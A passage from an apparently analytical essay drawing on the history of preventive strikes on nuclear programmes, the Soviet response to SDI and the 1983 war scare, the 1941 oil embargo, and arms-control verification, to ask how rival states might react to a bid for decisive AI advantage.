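This is only partly a failure for the theory, because Israel and Iran had already exchanged direct fire in 2024 and so had the violent history that Fuhrmann and Kreps thought important. Their reasoning about dispersed facilities held up worse. Dispersal did not prevent the attack, which should worry those who recommend spreading out AI data centres to deter one. The Israeli military called the operation "preemptive", but the prime minister justified it by a threat that Iran might pose later, which would make it preventive.

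By March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and President Trump cited preventing nuclear proliferation as a justification. Jacobin's *The Iran War Will Probably Increase Nuclear Weapons Globally* (2026) argues that the war set a dangerous precedent at a time when American allies were considering their own nuclear arsenals. The article is an opinion piece, and it is too early to know whether the attack, which was meant to preserve one side's advantage, will encourage more countries to seek nuclear weapons.

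Being civilian did little to protect several of these facilities. Iraq's Osiraq reactor was under international inspection when Israel destroyed it in 1981, and Iran was building the Bushehr plant to generate electricity when Iraq bombed it. Fuhrmann explains that reactors can serve civilian or military purposes, and that rivals with a violent history tend to assume the worst. Large AI models are at least as hard to classify. Inspections of AI projects might reassure a government that was only mildly worried, but Osiraq suggests that they could fail to reassure one that expected the inspected state to break its word later.

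Peacetime raids modestly delayed the targeted nuclear programmes, while wartime raids often missed their targets or left unknown facilities untouched. The most effective strikes came well before the target country was close to building a bomb, which is also when an attacker's legal case is weakest. MAIM's critics foresee a similar timing problem with strikes on AI projects.

Open attack is also less common than covert action. Doreen Horschig's dataset for *Turning a Blind Eye* covers preventive action, including covert operations, against nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023. Assassination was the most common method, followed by airstrikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and, more recently, drones, and the overall trend was upward. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* describes a separate dataset in which at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed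 scientists from nine national programmes. This fits the expectation that rivals would begin with covert interference, though the debate about AI has focused much more on data centres than on researchers.

The parallel is weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most in AI, because both already have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann found very few cases in which anyone considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered hitting Chinese facilities in 1969, and Libya looked for partners to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1981. Only Iraq carried out an attack, firing Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, when it was already at war with an American-led coalition. The missiles landed far from the reactor.

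Nuclear deterrence is an obvious explanation, but another is that a preventive attack on a state's nuclear programme can no longer achieve its main purpose once the state has the bomb. If a nuclear-armed country had an unfinished AI project, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack early and a strong reason not to attack at all. The closest match in this record is probably China in 1969, which had tested a bomb five years earlier but still had only a small force that the Soviet Union could expect to grow. Soviet leaders seriously considered a strike but decided against it.

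## The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative and the 1983 war scare

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) offers better evidence than counts of past attacks about how a rival reasons while the leader's project is still being planned. President Ronald Reagan announced this research programme, nicknamed Star Wars by critics, in March 1983. Its goal was a system that could shoot down nuclear missiles in flight, but it never produced a working one. If it had succeeded and the Soviet Union had had no equivalent, the United States might have gained a decisive strategic advantage. Some Soviet documents are now open, so historians can compare what Moscow said in public with what its officials decided in private.

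The Soviet response to SDI is one of the best-documented reactions to a bid of this kind. However, there is only weak evidence for the popular claims that fear of SDI helped bring the superpowers to the brink of war in November 1983 and that the cost of matching it bankrupted the Soviet Union.

### Why a shield could look like a weapon

The value of a missile shield depends on who fires first. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union has 8,000 warheads that can reach the United States, and the shield can stop 500. Against an all-out Soviet attack, the shield is nearly useless, because 7,500 warheads get through. But if the United States strikes first and destroys 95 percent of the Soviet force, only 400 warheads are left for retaliation, and the shield can stop them all. A shield too weak to stop a full attack might therefore still protect a country from retaliation if it strikes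 first.

The United States was developing two very accurate missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), a study of Warsaw Pact archives, found that Soviet-bloc analysts feared these missiles would destroy most of the Soviet arsenal and SDI would intercept the rest. In 1985 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told his American counterpart that the threat was "clear almost to the point of being primitive".

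American officials applied the same logic to Soviet defences. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), quotes an American intelligence estimate from the period, in which analysts doubted that Soviet leaders would have much confidence in their defences against a full-scale American attack but thought they would value those defences against a weakened retaliation. In a 1987 speech reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Reagan spoke of the danger if the Soviet Union had a defence and America did not.

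When Reagan announced the programme, he acknowledged that defences paired with offensive weapons "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy" (Reagan Library, 2020). He denied seeking military superiority and said the work would probably take decades. But earlier in the same speech he had asked for support for new bombers and missile submarines, so his budget already paired the two. Jervis found the security dilemma milder when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, and in this case they did not.

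### From Operation RYAN to the Pershing missiles

Soviet fears of a first strike predated SDI. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reports that in 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The KGB made detecting such an attack its top priority, in an effort known as RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In May 1981 the Soviet navy also set out to have submarines under repair ready to launch within 48 hours, down from eight days.

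RYAN's planners wanted officers abroad to watch for signs of a coming attack, such as full car parks at government buildings, the removal of museum treasures or a mass slaughter of livestock. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. Officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but two of them thought their station had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow. This is a worse version of Schelling's warning-system problem, because the people reading the signals had a reason to exaggerate them.

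Andropov was calmer in private. In July 1981, according to Miles, he told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He said they wanted superiority so they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". The declining state in Fearon's model has the same worry.

Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, answered Reagan's March 1983 speech within days in an interview with *Pravda*. According to the American embassy's summary in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*, he argued that the United States wanted to be able to strike first and leave the Soviet Union unable to strike back. He also argued that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, had inseparably linked defensive and offensive weapons. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* quoted him calling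 the shield "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union".

Relations then worsened for reasons that had little to do with SDI:

| Date | Event | Connection with SDI |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | The KGB begins RYAN | None, since it came first |
| January 1983 | Soviet forces adopt a new alert condition for a surprise attack | None, since it came first |
| 23 March 1983 | Reagan announces the research programme | |
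| 1 September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing 269 people | None known |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites falsely report an American missile launch | None known |
| 7–11 November 1983 | NATO practises the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer 83 | Indirect at most, through general mistrust |
| November–December 1983 | American missiles begin to arrive in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators leave the arms talks | None, since NATO had decided on the missiles in 1979 |

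The Pershing II missiles going to West Germany worried Moscow more immediately than the Strategic Defense Initiative did. Soviet specialists estimated their flight time at five or six minutes, and the commander of Soviet missile defences called the new weapons a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple".

SDI hardly figured in Soviet planning in 1983. Podvig checked the agenda of the commission that oversaw the defence industry for the third quarter of that year and found about 20 meetings, none of which concerned the American programme. Washington did not formally establish SDI until January 1984, and Soviet officials did not grasp its scale until later. In August 1983 Moscow proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing its own anti-satellite weapons, but both steps continued earlier policies. Reagan's speech confirmed what many Soviet leaders already believed about American intentions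 but did not change much of what they did that year.

### How close did war come?

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practised authorising and communicating the use of nuclear weapons. The 1983 scenario began with Soviet troops invading West Germany and ended with an all-out nuclear attack on the Warsaw Pact. Soviet planners thought a real NATO attack might begin under cover of an exercise. The Soviet Union had itself used exercises as cover for moving troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

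The case for a serious scare rests mainly on Western intelligence. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It drew on reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, and on observations of Soviet forces. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. Air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The Soviets flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises.

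The Board concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" about a real attack, and that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a "hair trigger". But it found the depth of Soviet concern hard to judge, and American intelligence had seen no large-scale mobilisation. The report remained secret until the National Security Archive (2015), a research institute at George Washington University, published it after a 12-year effort to have it declassified.

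Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for American air forces in Europe during the exercise, wrote a memorandum about it in 1989. According to an extract from the National Security Archive, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert on 2 November. Another document from the archive describes an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

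Perroots knew of the alert at the time and chose not to recommend that American forces raise their readiness. He later asked what might have happened if they had begun to prepare, a question quoted in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). The State Department published the memorandum in 2021 but later removed the Able Archer papers from its official history. The National Security Archive republished them in 2025 in *The Censored History of Able Archer 83*.

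The sceptics, including the historians Vojtech Mastny, Mark Kramer and Simon Miles, rely mostly on Warsaw Pact documents and interviews with former Pact officials. Miles argues that Gordievsky is the source, directly or indirectly, of most claims that war was near. Gordievsky said that during the exercise he saw a telegram warning of an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it. Kramer thinks that KGB officers passed on rumours and that Gordievsky misinterpreted them.

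East German intelligence knew the scenario in advance and did not take it as a sign of NATO's plans. It also had a spy at NATO headquarters, who reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, would have had to approve a preemptive strike. It had held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt almost entirely with domestic matters. Andropov was gravely ill by then, and his bodyguards remembered no urgent visits from advisers.

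Miles also points out that RYAN was unfinished. Its designers wanted computers to combine the warning signs, but they did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986, so it is very unlikely that a RYAN computer could have led anyone to launch an attack. Soviet leaders may still have received alarming reports, since KGB officers were already collecting information by hand.

Miles also argues that the Soviets did not fear a real strike because they ended their alert on 9 November, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons. According to the Board, however, many Soviet aircraft were still grounded on 10 November, and the alert ended by the 11th. The false alarm of 26 September is similarly ambiguous. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the warning, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once. Miles takes this as evidence that commanders did not expect an attack,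 but he also notes that it reflected their limited confidence in their own technology.

Most KGB archives remain closed to historians, so neither side has the records that would settle the dispute. Western intelligence is good evidence of Soviet air activity but poor evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. Former officials knew more about those beliefs, but many spoke years later and had reasons to play down a panic. Miles (2021) repeated his view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, a month after the release of the Perroots memorandum.

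The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled. Soviet leaders probably did not expect war or consider starting one, while some air units in Germany and Poland prepared for the possibility. In that case, the greatest danger was that the Americans would make similar preparations. If Perroots had recommended a counter-alert, Soviet commanders would have seen American forces making real preparations during an exercise, which they had been told to look for.

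American analysts at first dismissed the fear as propaganda. In a December 1983 study described by the National Security Archive, the CIA concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war. The Board objected more to the method behind this conclusion than to the conclusion itself. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour and estimate both how likely it was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. By this reasoning, a leader could treat a rival's fear as real even while thinking it was probably feigned.

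### Copying the shield, then learning to defeat it

The Soviet Union responded slowly to SDI. Podvig reconstructs the response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes that broadly imitated the American one. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, and SK-1000 covered space-based missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. The government wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed its own shield, but it did not commit to building one.

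Most of the projects in SK-1000 were years old. It included nearly every Soviet space launcher and satellite programme, even the Mir space station, probably because the label gave industry more reliable access to money. Soviet scientists were much less enthusiastic. An official commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of laser and other directed-energy weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had already abandoned a laser programme for missile defence in 1978 after disappointing results.

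The Skif space laser project, which began in 1976, shows how quickly Soviet priorities changed. In 1985 the government ordered an early launch, although the laser was not ready and the spacecraft would be little more than a mock-up. By early 1987 the launch risked embarrassing Soviet negotiators, who were trying to limit weapons in space, so officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft took off in May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on the project had stopped by September.

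Soviet planners had meanwhile turned to defeating a shield instead of copying it. In October 1986 the Politburo asked the military and industry to speed up work on countermeasures, and the government approved the resulting programmes in 1987. Engineers studied missiles that burned their fuel faster, leaving less time to hit them on the way up, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot for long. Other designs used decoys, or split into several parts early in flight to present more targets. A separate programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would attack the shield's satellites. Soviet estimates put its cost at about 5 percent of D-20's and less than 1 percent of SK-1000's.

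Very little of the Soviet response to SDI reached service. The missile countermeasures were contingency plans, mainly for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Three projects had reached flight tests by 1990: two anti-satellite systems, IS-MU and Naryad-V, and a gliding warhead called Albatros, designed to evade defences. IS-MU entered service in April 1991, and Russia retired it in 1993. Albatros outlasted the Soviet Union, although the American shield it was meant to counter was never built. Russia tested the glider again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to newer American missile defences.

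### Reykjavik and the offer to share

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons. At his meeting with Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, he offered to halve strategic arsenals and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. By the end of the meeting, the two men were discussing abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. But Gorbachev would agree only if the United States confined SDI to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew his concessions. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, his retrospective on the meeting, SDI's first chief scientist, Yonas, describes a history of deception, misunderstandings and missed opportunities.

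Reagan had tried to remove the Soviet objection by offering to share the technology. He argued that if both countries had a shield, neither would need to fear the other's. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States was already refusing to share even oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery.

Reagan also gave up nothing by making the offer, a weakness that Patell and Guest's costly signals are meant to avoid. A later president would have had to carry it out, and Walter Mondale, Reagan's opponent in the 1984 election, had said in a televised debate that he would not share such advanced technology with the Soviet Union. Sharing a working shield would have been risky, because a rival that understood the design could look for ways to defeat it. The United States would therefore have had a strong reason to break the promise once the shield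 worked.

Gorbachev's proposed ban on tests in space would have delayed the programme, and it relied less on a future president's goodwill because other countries could have watched for violations. It was too demanding for Reagan because it restricted the project itself, whereas sharing the technology would have restricted only what he did with the result.

The deadlock ended without an agreement on SDI. In February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would sign a treaty on intermediate-range missiles separately from any deal on space weapons, and he and Reagan signed it that December while SDI continued. Podvig argues that confidence in cheap countermeasures allowed Soviet leaders to go ahead with arms cuts. The Soviet government did not formally approve the countermeasure programmes until after Gorbachev's announcement, but a planning paper from January 1987 had already examined what to do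 if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Soviet leaders also had a more immediate reason to sign, since the treaty would remove the Pershing II missiles.

### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union?

Podvig found no sign that SDI made the Soviet Union spend a great deal more, which counts against the argument that SDI won the Cold War by forcing Moscow into a race it could not afford. The most expensive projects in the Soviet response, such as the missile defences around Moscow and the Energiya-Buran launcher, existed before Reagan's speech. Most of the others never got beyond paper studies, and those that did were among the cheapest. Soviet officials did not seriously discuss moving money from the military to civilian industry until about 1988, after they had made their main decisions about SDI.

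The figures for Soviet military spending are too unreliable to measure the cost of responding to SDI directly, so Podvig judges it mostly by which weapons the country tested and built. Military spending as a whole was certainly a heavy burden. Fear of a future race may also have strengthened Gorbachev's wish for reform, even if the race itself cost little. Yonas still believes that SDI played some part in the Soviet Union's collapse, which is a different claim from saying that it bankrupted the country, but the archives contain little evidence for his view. Judging by the archives, SDI complicated the arms talks and strengthened the Soviet officials who favoured confrontation.

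The costs to the United States, which made the bid, are easier to see. It had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the twentieth century, according to the Center for History and New Media at George Mason University, and had no operable system.

### Why the bid did not provoke an attack

The Soviet Union had strong motives to stop SDI but did not attack anything to do so. Its leaders had time, since Reagan said at the outset that the work might not be finished before the end of the century, and Soviet scientists were at least as doubtful. In the bargaining example, a long enough delay makes waiting better than fighting at once, even for a rival that expects nothing after the leader's project succeeds. If the two sides divide the prize equally until then, a delay of nine periods is enough. The rival can also decide to attack later, and may find a better option in the meantime.

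The Soviet Union found countermeasures that cost far less than the proposed American missile shield. It also kept enough nuclear weapons throughout to make attacking it suicidal, so it did not need to act while it still could. A rival facing a bid for superintelligence might have neither advantage. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive even superintelligence, but nobody yet knows whether a cheap countermeasure to such a bid exists.

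Announcing SDI early therefore made it less dangerous in one respect, because the Soviet Union had years to learn that it could tolerate the project. But the political damage also came early. The dispute over SDI blocked an agreement at Reykjavik while the shield was still a research programme, and the Soviet defence industry used SDI to win approval for its own weapons. Podvig thinks that if the arms talks had failed, new anti-satellite weapons and missiles would have made the nuclear balance less stable whether or not SDI worked.

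## The 1941 oil embargo and Japan's decision for war

In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off Japan's main supply of oil. Unlike the Soviet leaders who faced SDI, Japan's leaders thought they had only months to respond, and that December they attacked Pearl Harbor. The provocation also differed from SDI because the United States was withholding something its rival already depended on.

### From export licences to a full embargo

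Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, reports that Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, with 75 to 80 percent of those imports coming from the United States. The United States produced 63 percent of the world's petroleum in 1940. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced only 3 percent, but they were the only other convenient source large enough to meet Japan's needs.

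American sanctions began with other goods and tightened as Japan, which had invaded China in 1937, continued to expand.

| Date | American measures | Japanese moves |
|---|---|---|
| January 1940 | End of the 1911 trade treaty with Japan | |
| July 1940 | Limits on aviation fuel, lubricants and some grades of steel and scrap iron | |
| September 1940 | Ban on all scrap iron | Alliance with Germany and Italy |
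| December 1940 – January 1941 | Bans on iron ore, steel, copper and other metals | |
| July 1941 | Freeze on Japanese assets (26 July) | Decision to take bases in southern Indochina (2 July), then entry of troops |
| August 1941 | No licences for oil | Proposal for a meeting between the two countries' leaders |
| 6 September 1941 | | Early October deadline for diplomacy |
| 5 November 1941 | | New deadline at the start of December |
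| 26 November 1941 | Note asking Japan to leave China and Indochina | Departure of the carrier force for Hawaii |
| 1–7 December 1941 | | Final decision for war, then the attack |

The freeze of 26 July required Japanese buyers to get an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend their frozen dollars. It was not meant to stop all oil shipments. President Franklin Roosevelt told his interior secretary that it would put a "noose around Japan's neck", which he could jerk now and then. But officials who wanted a harder line, led by Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every request. Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost between half and three quarters of its foreign trade.

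Historians disagree about how far Roosevelt intended the total embargo. In October 1940 he told his senior diplomats that cutting off oil would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies, and he repeated the warning two days after ordering the freeze. Yet when he discovered in August that no oil was leaving for Japan, he let the embargo stand. Record suggests that he may have feared looking weak, needed the hardliners' support for his policy in Europe, or decided that a Japanese advance was coming anyway. Record also mentions evidence that Roosevelt took a tougher line after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June, to turn Japan south, away from Siberia. The total embargo was probably not his original plan, but he made it his policy by choosing not to reverse it.

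Japan's leaders could see only the result. According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a history written from the Japanese navy's standpoint, they had estimated the chance of a complete economic break at 50 percent or less. A policy can affect a rival more harshly than the leader who set it intended, and the rival has little reason to assume that this was an accident.

### How oil set the deadline

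Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal use. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet could fight for about a year and a half. At the end of October, Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, presented oil forecasts for a war in which Japan captured the southern oil fields. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, another postwar Japanese history, gives his figures for new supply and remaining stocks. They start from a reserve of 8.4 million tons, and the last column shows the rates of use they imply.

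| Year of war | New oil (million tons) | Left at the end of the year | Implied use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.85 | 2.55 | 6.7 |
| Second | 2.6 | 0.15 | 5.0 |
| Third | 5.3 | 0.7 | 4.75 |

Without any new supply, the reserve would have lasted about 16 months at these rates. Even if the conquest went to plan, Japan would end the second year with enough oil for only about 11 days. Suzuki warned that if Japan waited until March 1942 to begin, it would run short by the middle of the second year and have to stop fighting.

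The army and navy had another reason to hurry. In a memorandum of 24 September, their chiefs of staff said they wanted to finish most of the southern campaign by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked in the north. They therefore had to start by mid-November, and they asked the government to choose between peace and war by 15 October.

The naval balance was also about to turn against Japan. In late 1941 its fleet had 70 percent of the American fleet's tonnage, and its planners correctly projected that, excluding losses, this would fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Congress had approved the main American shipbuilding programme in July 1940, a year before the oil embargo, so Japan would have had a motive for preventive war even without the embargo. This makes the case an imperfect test of whether denial alone provokes an attack, although the embargo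 greatly shortened the time Japan had to act.

### What Japan's leaders said about waiting

Records survive from the conferences where ministers and military chiefs debated the decision. On 6 September, Suzuki told one conference that Japan's national power was "declining day by day". Two months later General Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. Nagano argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and should therefore fight.

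A paper prepared for the September conference warned that any concession would only give the United States time to grow stronger and demand more, until Japan lay "prostrate at the feet of the United States". This closely resembles the commitment problem in Fearon's model, with Japan as the declining state.

Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war. The same paper called an American surrender "well-nigh impossible" and stated their hope that Japanese victories in Southeast Asia, or Germany's defeat of Britain, would turn American opinion against fighting on. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told an earlier prime minister that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year" but had no confidence beyond that. The embargo did not improve Japan's prospects in a war, but it made waiting look much worse.

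Some of Japan's leaders initially wanted to avoid war. In *Japan's Decision for War*, an American military history, Louis Morton reports that after the freeze Nagano first advised dropping the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with the United States. Prince Fumimaro Konoye, prime minister until October, asked to meet Roosevelt. The Americans wanted the main issues settled first, and the meeting never took place.

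On 12 October Konoye argued for more negotiations, and two days later he urged Tojo, then his war minister, to give in "for a time". Tojo refused, because an agreement would have meant withdrawing troops from China. Konoye resigned on 16 October. The Emperor told Tojo's new government to reconsider the whole question without regard to the September decision, but it reached much the same conclusion on 5 November.

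The deadline helped those who wanted war. In a translation held by the University of Virginia, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October. According to Morton, Tojo understood the Japanese phrase as a decision to fight, but Konoye apparently did not. In October, Tojo reminded Konoye that Konoye had been present and had agreed. The military had wanted a date mainly to organise its preparations, but the date had become a commitment that Konoye had to argue his way out of.

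These records show what the leaders told one another, which may differ from what they privately believed. At the 5 November conference, Suzuki described the prospects of supplying a long war as excellent, six days after presenting forecasts that left almost no margin. The participants had agreed on the policy by then, and he may have been defending it.

### Three explanations for the decision

Acheson thought that no rational Japanese leader could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. In 1988 the political scientist Scott Sagan rejected the view that Japan had acted irrationally. In a passage Record quotes, he describes a long and agonising debate between "two repugnant alternatives". On this reading, a weaker country can weigh the odds sensibly and still attack a much stronger one, because it expects peace to be even worse. The stronger country therefore cannot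 count on its obvious superiority to keep it safe.

In Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory, dependence on trade encourages peace as long as a state expects the trade to continue, because war would interrupt it. If the state expects to lose the trade, the same dependence becomes a reason to seize what it needs. Japan had relied on American oil for years without attacking the United States. The theory implies that a credible promise of future oil might have kept the peace, but a few extra shipments would not have.

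Record attributes Japan's decision for war to national pride as well as economic fear. The United States would not restore trade until Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China. Record argues that this meant giving up Japan's empire and great-power status, which Japanese leaders found more shameful than defeat. Tojo's quarrel with Konoye supports this view, since it was about China rather than the quantity of oil.

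Oil and status are hard to separate, however, because Japan wanted an empire partly to free itself from American suppliers. Its last offer, in November, asked for oil, help in obtaining supplies from the Dutch East Indies, and an end to American interference in its dealings with China. In return, Japan would advance no further in Southeast Asia and would move its troops out of southern Indochina. The secretary of state, Cordell Hull, thought that accepting would be "virtually a surrender". American military leaders favoured a temporary compromise to gain time, but the Chinese government protested strongly, and the United States never proposed one. Nobody can know whether trading limited oil for restraint would have worked.

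The American terms were also unclear about whether "China" included Manchuria, a question of great importance to Japan, which had seized the region in 1931. When the president of the Emperor's advisory council asked about this at the final conference on 1 December, the foreign minister was not sure but believed that it did. Japan's leaders assumed the harsher meaning without confirming it, though the demand was part of their reason for going to war.

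### The case against blaming the embargo

Japan had been fighting in China for four years when the oil stopped, and its army had wanted to expand into Southeast Asia since at least 1936. The policy adopted on 2 July 1941, reproduced in *Japanese Imperial Policy*, already called for an advance into the "Southern Regions". Morton quotes another line, in which the leaders declared that the possibility of war with Britain and America would not deter them. The asset freeze came more than three weeks later, in response to the move into Indochina.

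Milder measures had also failed. The bans on metals did not get Japan out of China or keep it from joining Germany and Italy. On 24 July Roosevelt offered Japan equal access to Indochina's food and raw materials if the territory became neutral, but the offer led to no agreement. If the United States had kept selling oil, it would have fuelled the Japanese forces it wanted to restrain. *Period of Tension* cites Gallup polls in which American support for checking Japan's expansion, even at the risk of war, rose from 57 percent in July to 70 percent in September.

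This is a strong defence of the American motive for the embargo, but it does not show that the embargo was harmless. The earlier sanctions gave Japanese leaders reason to fear that oil would be next, which made the southern oil fields more attractive. Their advance then brought about the embargo they feared. The two sides' aims also conflicted, so better communication alone would not have ended the dispute.

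Record is inconsistent on whether the war could have been avoided. He calls it "probably inevitable" by the end of 1941, given Japan's ambitions, but later says the United States might well have avoided it by accepting some Japanese dominance in Manchuria and northern China. The evidence best supports the more limited conclusion that Japanese expansion created the conflict, while the embargo largely determined its timing and gave those who wanted war their best argument.

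The need for oil does not fully explain the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan could have attacked only the British and Dutch colonies, and Roosevelt would then have struggled to persuade Congress to declare war. The army at first wanted to start with Malaya and leave the American-held Philippines until last, to delay American entry into the war. The navy objected that American ships and aircraft in the Philippines could cut the route to the captured oil. Its leaders also believed that the United States would fight for Britain in any case.

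American attempts at deterrence reinforced this reasoning. Roosevelt had kept the fleet in Hawaii since 1940 to discourage Japan from moving south, but Yamamoto pointed out that this also put the fleet within Japan's reach. The United States then began sending bombers to the Philippines before it had enough forces there to defend them, which gave Japan a reason to strike early.

### When denial led to war

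Four conditions came together in 1941. Oil was vital to Japan, and it had no substitute, since the Planning Board had concluded that synthetic fuel could not fill the gap. Japan's oil stocks were limited, so its leaders had little time to act. Japan could reach replacement oil in the Dutch East Indies, which neither the Dutch nor the British could defend. And the United States would resume supplies only on terms that Japan's leaders would not accept.

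Japan did not go to war over the American ban on scrap iron exports in September 1940. Its steel industry depended heavily on that scrap, and after the ban it drew on stockpiles and ran well below capacity. The loss was serious, but it did not threaten to immobilise the navy by a known date. Japan might also not have attacked in 1941 if another condition had been absent. If the Dutch oil fields had been out of reach, for example, war would only have used up Japan's oil faster. One case cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary, but this one shows how each added to the pressure.

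Japan's leaders also had to believe that conquest would solve their problem, and they were too optimistic. The Planning Board assumed that Japan would lose between 800,000 and 1 million tons of shipping a year and could make up the losses. By the end of the war's second year, Japan was losing ships faster than it could build them. A target can therefore tempt a rival to attack even if it only appears to be an adequate replacement for what the rival has been denied.

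RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) applies the Pearl Harbor parallel to AI. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", one of the eight possible futures it describes, China sees the American lead in AI growing while the United States denies it advanced semiconductors. China's leaders fear economic strangulation, a loss of control at home and permanent inferiority, much as Japan's leaders feared decline in 1941. China might respond by threatening or using force to gain control of Taiwan and its chip factories.

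Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for the size of their consequences rather than their probability, so this one is not a forecast. They point out that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, both of which could restrain it. But they think these restraints might fail if Chinese leaders came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AGI was decisive for national power. In the scenario, China fears losing a vital supply and falling permanently behind, as Japan did. American chip controls can contribute to both fears, but they would reproduce Japan's situation only if the other conditions were also present.

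## What rivals infer from secret projects

Japan's leaders knew exactly which supplies they had lost in 1941, but a government facing a secret AI project would have to guess how serious the threat was. If the leader in AI keeps its project closed, rivals may assume the worst, but opening it to them would show them what to copy and where to attack.

### Why openness is dangerous too

In principle, a leader could calm its rivals by letting them inspect everything. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states hardly ever do this. Although rivals could save much of their military spending by agreeing to arm less, each fears that the other would cheat in secret. Inspectors with free access could rule that out, but while checking that a base holds no banned weapons, they would also learn how to attack it.

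Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that might pursue an arms project and one that monitors the first. For an agreement to work, the monitor must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other state is better off complying. But the monitor must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If monitoring revealed only whether the other side was complying, the two could always reach an agreement, however powerful the forbidden weapon. The monitor would see a project start and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would risk nothing by signing.

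Suppose the two states are dividing a prize worth 10 in total, with the same discount factor of 0.9 as in the bargaining example. A war today would give the monitor 6.5 and the other state 2. If the project succeeded, the state that built it could secure 8. Working on it costs 0.05 per period. Without an agreement, the monitor attacks. The conditions that Coe and Vaynman derive then set these limits on an agreement:

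| Chance that a secret project succeeds in one period | Lowest workable chance of detecting it in that period | Most that inspections can add to the monitor's gain from war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 0.96 |
| 15% | 49% | 0.66 |
| 20% | 70% | 0.36 |

(The numbers are illustrative. The middle column assumes that inspectors learn nothing else of military value, and its figures would be higher if they did.) A faster project needs closer monitoring, but inspectors must also learn less incidental information for the agreement to hold. It will be hard to meet both requirements if AI progress is fast.

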